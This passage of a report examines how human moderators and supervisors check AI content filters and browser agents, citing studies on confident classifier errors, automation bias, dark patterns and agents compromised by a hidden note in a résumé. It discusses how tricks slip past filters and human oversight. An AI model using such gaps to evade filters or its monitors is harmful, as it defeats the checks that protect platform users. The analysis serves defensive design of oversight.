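| Source of the labels | Share of errors made with over 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| People | 2–14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11–30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 21–39% |

If a platform escalates only decisions below 90% confidence, moderators will not see errors the classifier makes with at least 90% confidence. A classifier can make fewer errors overall but more of these high-confidence errors. Suppose one classifier makes 200 errors, 8% of them with high confidence, and another makes 180, 20% of them with high confidence. Moderators would not see 16 of the first classifier's errors and 36 of the second's.

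One comment combined a line about taking people as they are, an emoji that suggested sarcasm, and the word "Leitkultur", which refers to the idea that immigrants should adopt a dominant German culture. The comment could be mocking either tolerance or the demand to assimilate. All three kinds of classifier chose the reading that most human annotators had rejected. The classifier with human labels was 88% confident, and the other two were 94% and 92% confident. If comments below 90% confidence went to a person, only the first classifier would have sent this one on.

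Neither this study nor the two on escalation and calibration compared a filter's confidence on the same items with and without a trick. There is good evidence that filters are often confidently wrong about ordinary content, but it isn't clear how much worse tricks make this.

### Audits, reports and appeals

Posts can reach moderators in ways that don't depend on the filter's confidence. The simplest is a random audit, in which moderators check a sample of the posts the filter passed, so an adversary can't influence which posts the platform picks.

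The difficulty is that violations are rare among passed posts. Suppose the filter passes a million posts, and 90 of them use a new trick. At 1,500 posts per shift, checking 1% of the million would take moderators about seven shifts. If they recognize 80% of the tricked posts they see, the chance that they find at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.8)⁹⁰ ≈ 51%

The real chance is probably lower, because people tend to miss a larger share of the things they rarely see. Even a successful audit leaves nearly all of the 90 posts up. Its main value is that it can reveal the trick, so the platform can search for similar posts or retrain the filter. A platform can improve its chances by sampling more from new accounts or widely seen posts.

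User reports cost less and can uncover tricks that people see through easily. Users reported all the original disguised posts in the Chinese study by Jian and colleagues. But people have to see a post before they can report it, so some of the harm has already happened. Reports are also unlikely when everyone who sees a coded post shares its author's views. There may be no one to report a jailbreak against a chatbot, since only the person who wrote the request sees it.

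Appeals mostly correct false alarms. People appeal when a platform removes their posts, but scammers whose posts get past the filter have no reason to.

### Accepting the machine's answer

Once a post reaches a moderator, the main concern is automation bias. This bias may explain why, in the study of safety questions, people who saw Claude's suggestions corrected fewer of its mistakes.

A larger experiment shows which mistakes people are likely to overlook. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves but presented them as coming from an AI. Only the last seven of the ten tables counted towards the results, and the suggested figure was wrong for four of those.

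Participants judged about two thirds of the figures correctly, only somewhat better than the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every figure.

The reviewers caught 82% of errors where a digit was mistyped and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong part of the table. But they caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Each percentage probably comes from only one or two tables, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

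Moderation mostly means applying rules, so the 31% is the most worrying result for a platform. A moderator may notice that a filter has misread a word but miss that it has misapplied an exception for satire. Participants also rejected a correct suggestion. In one table, the suggested figure was correct for a technical reason, but only 21% of them accepted it.

Every participant saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made without one. Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This extra work led them to reject fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was no lower.

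A platform could create the same problem by accident. If a moderator can confirm a filter's "acceptable" rating with one click but has to choose a rule and write a reason to overturn it, more violations will probably stay up.

Beck and colleagues also found that people with favourable views of AI missed more of its errors, while sceptics caught more but rejected more correct figures. Neither a bonus for the most accurate participants nor the AI's early record made a clear difference. People who first saw three wrong figures did about as well afterwards as those who first saw three right ones. A platform therefore can't assume that moderators will become more careful after seeing the filter fail a few times.

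### Rejecting a machine's accusation

People don't always defer to a machine, and in an experiment on lie detection they were especially reluctant to accept its accusations. For *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people short accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation. Each account came with a verdict from a supposed AI, on a scale from certainly deceptive to certainly true. Some participants learned that the AI was right 89% of the time, others 54%.

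Participants then gave their own verdicts on the same 100-point scale. Their verdicts were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's when it had rated an account deceptive, and 5 points closer to "deceptive" when it had rated an account true. The more confidently the AI rated an account as deceptive, the further participants moved from its verdict.

Part of that last result is arithmetic, because someone who ignores the AI and always answers near the middle will differ more from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. The difference between accusations and verdicts of truth is harder to explain this way, but it fits the truth bias people show when they judge lies without help.

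Loconte and colleagues also calculated how often a randomly chosen true account would be rated more truthful than a randomly chosen lie. The figure was 90% for the accurate AI alone and 76% for people who saw its verdicts. There was no group without an AI, but people in earlier experiments did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the AI probably helped participants a lot. They would have done better still by copying its answers.

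In moderation, this tendency and automation bias can both lead to misses, even though the evidence for them seems contradictory. If a filter passes a fraudulent advertisement, a moderator may accept that decision. If the filter correctly flags it, the moderator may find the seller's story convincing and restore the advertisement. Moderators don't have to confront the people they judge, though, so they may be less reluctant to accuse someone than the participants were.

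The effect of a machine's advice also depends on the case, as the disputes from Dianping showed.

### People who supervise AI agents

A person who supervises an AI agent has a similar job to a moderator who checks a filter. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 22 people carry out eight online tasks themselves and watch recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, carrying out eight others. Each task involved one of 16 deceptive website designs. While watching, people could skip the task or let the agent continue.

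People avoided the designs more often when they supervised (85% of the time, averaged over the 16 designs) than when they worked alone (72%). The paper's text reports improvement for 14 designs, but its table shows improvement for 10, no change for 4 and worse results for 2. Only about 11 people saw each design in each condition, so most of the differences for individual designs are unreliable.

These figures are most useful for moderation when compared with an earlier test, in which Operator on its own avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. When people supervised the agent, those five had the lowest avoidance rates, averaging 54%. For example, people avoided a misleadingly worded checkbox 82% of the time but an unnecessary demand to register only 25% of the time.

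The agent escalated by stopping to ask, and it stopped in the right places. The designs still worked nearly half the time, because people often saw nothing wrong with what they were approving. Some thought having to register was normal. People did even worse without the agent, avoiding these five designs only 33% of the time.

Supervisors often avoided a manipulative design without recognizing it. They skipped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. They also reported noticing manipulation slightly less often than when they worked alone, and several had looked only at the product the agent chose. A moderator who sees only the sentence a filter highlighted could similarly miss a violation elsewhere in the post.

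People do much worse when someone has manipulated the agent. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked on tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised, for instance through a hidden note in a résumé. With only a general warning at the start, fewer than one person in ten noticed anything unusual. An alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious raised this to about a quarter. The paper gives conflicting figures for how many people received each kind of warning, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

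Technical experts did no better than other participants. Most people had said beforehand that they often checked an AI's work. Outside the laboratory, a system can interrupt people with an alert only if it detects that something is wrong, so a trick that leaves a filter confident won't trigger the alert either.

### Ways to divide the work

No single arrangement protects against every kind of trick. The costs in the table assume a million posts and 1,500 reviews per shift.

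| Arrangement | Tricks it answers best | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter first, then people for doubtful posts | Tricks that leave the filter unsure | About 7 shifts if 1% are doubtful | Confident misses never reach a person |
| Filter and person both review everything | Readable disguises, hidden instructions and altered images | About 667 shifts | Both can miss a code or believe a lie |
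| Filter's verdict hidden until the person decides | Tricks that fool the filter, if the post reaches a person | Slower reviews, plus a way to settle disagreements | Brings no extra posts to people |
| A second, different filter | Tricks that exploit one filter's design | Mostly computing | The two filters may share weaknesses |
| Specialists with full context | Coded language, impersonation and false claims | Minutes per post instead of seconds | Someone has to realize that a post needs a specialist |

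Parallel review does best in the invented case. Moderators would see all 300 violations that the filter didn't flag and miss 60 of them, whether or not the trick had moved 90 from doubtful to passed. In practice they would probably miss more, since people and models tend to miss some of the same posts. Few platforms could afford to review everything this way, but some may be able to do it for a small category with serious consequences, such as advertisements for investments.

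Hiding the filter's verdict is an easy way to keep moderators' judgments independent, but it isn't enough if they see only escalated posts, because they will know the filter was unsure about each one. Moderators who see only flagged posts can guess the verdict just as easily. A platform can solve this by mixing in a random sample of posts that the filter confidently passed, which also serves as an audit of the filter.

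When the filter is a better judge than the moderator, hiding its verdict deprives the moderator of useful information. The platform could instead record the moderator's first decision, then show the filter's verdict and let the moderator reconsider. The platform would then know what the moderator thought independently, although automation bias could still affect the second decision.

A second filter helps most if it works from different information, such as a picture of the page instead of the extracted text. Disagreement between the two filters would then be a good reason to call a moderator. Using another company's model on the same text is a weaker safeguard, because different models often make the same mistakes.

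Specialists, such as members of the community concerned or moderators who can see an account's history, are best placed to catch tricks that depend on missing knowledge. But at five minutes per case, roughly the pace at FanBase, a specialist gets through about 96 cases in an eight-hour shift instead of 1,500. Specialists also see only the posts that are sent to them. If neither the filter nor an ordinary moderator suspects a post about gardening, it won't reach the person who knows what the plant stands for.

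Platforms can also choose in advance which posts a filter may decide on, instead of relying on its confidence in each one. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested an early version of this approach with 240 people recruited online. Participants looked at how a filter handled comments containing particular words, then chose the words for which they trusted it. The filter could act only on comments that contained at least one of the chosen words.

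This made the filter's flags more accurate. When the filter had learned from comments in the same community, the combination did better than either the filter or the participants' keyword rules alone. When the filter had learned from different data, the combination did better than the filter alone but not better than the keyword rules alone. The method mainly prevents false alarms. It would do little against disguise, because the rule no longer applies to a post if someone misspells the chosen word.

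A platform could apply the same idea to misses by sending whole categories to people, such as all advertisements from sellers who joined that week. A trick that raises the filter's confidence wouldn't prevent this review, though a seller could avoid it by buying an older account.

False alarms limit all of these arrangements. Lai and colleagues set up a filter to report toxic comments to the volunteer moderators of a Reddit community, but it raised so many false alarms that the moderators asked them to turn it off.

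### Legal duties and current practice

European law requires human involvement mainly after a user complains. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, online platforms must give users at least six months to contest moderation decisions. Platforms can't decide these complaints by automated means alone, and "appropriately qualified staff" must supervise the decisions. Users can complain when a platform removes their post or leaves up one they reported. Micro and small companies are generally exempt.

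The Act doesn't require a person to make the original decision. It also doesn't specify how long the person handling a complaint must spend on it, or whether they may see the software's recommendation first. Platforms must handle complaints diligently, but it is unclear whether confirming a recommendation within a few seconds meets that standard. A platform could therefore involve a person who exercises very little independent judgment.

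Other parts of the Act make it easier for items the filter missed to reach people. Platforms must give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organizations that national regulators have recognized for their expertise. They may know a code that the platform's own moderators don't. The largest platforms must also publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language, which gives a rough idea of whether any of them could understand local slang.

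Large platforms combine several of the arrangements in the table. Meta has used software for most removals on Facebook, but people have handled notices of illegal content, final decisions on disabled accounts, and most removals involving incitement or harassment.

Meta has reportedly handed half of its human review requests to language models, so in those cases a second model now does what a person used to do. This is cheaper and may be more accurate on average. But it gives less protection against tricks that work on language models in general, and the more similar the two models are, the less protection it gives.

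The EU's complaint rules still help someone whose post Meta wrongly removed, but they do much less about a disguised post that gets past every model, because a person has to notice and report it first.
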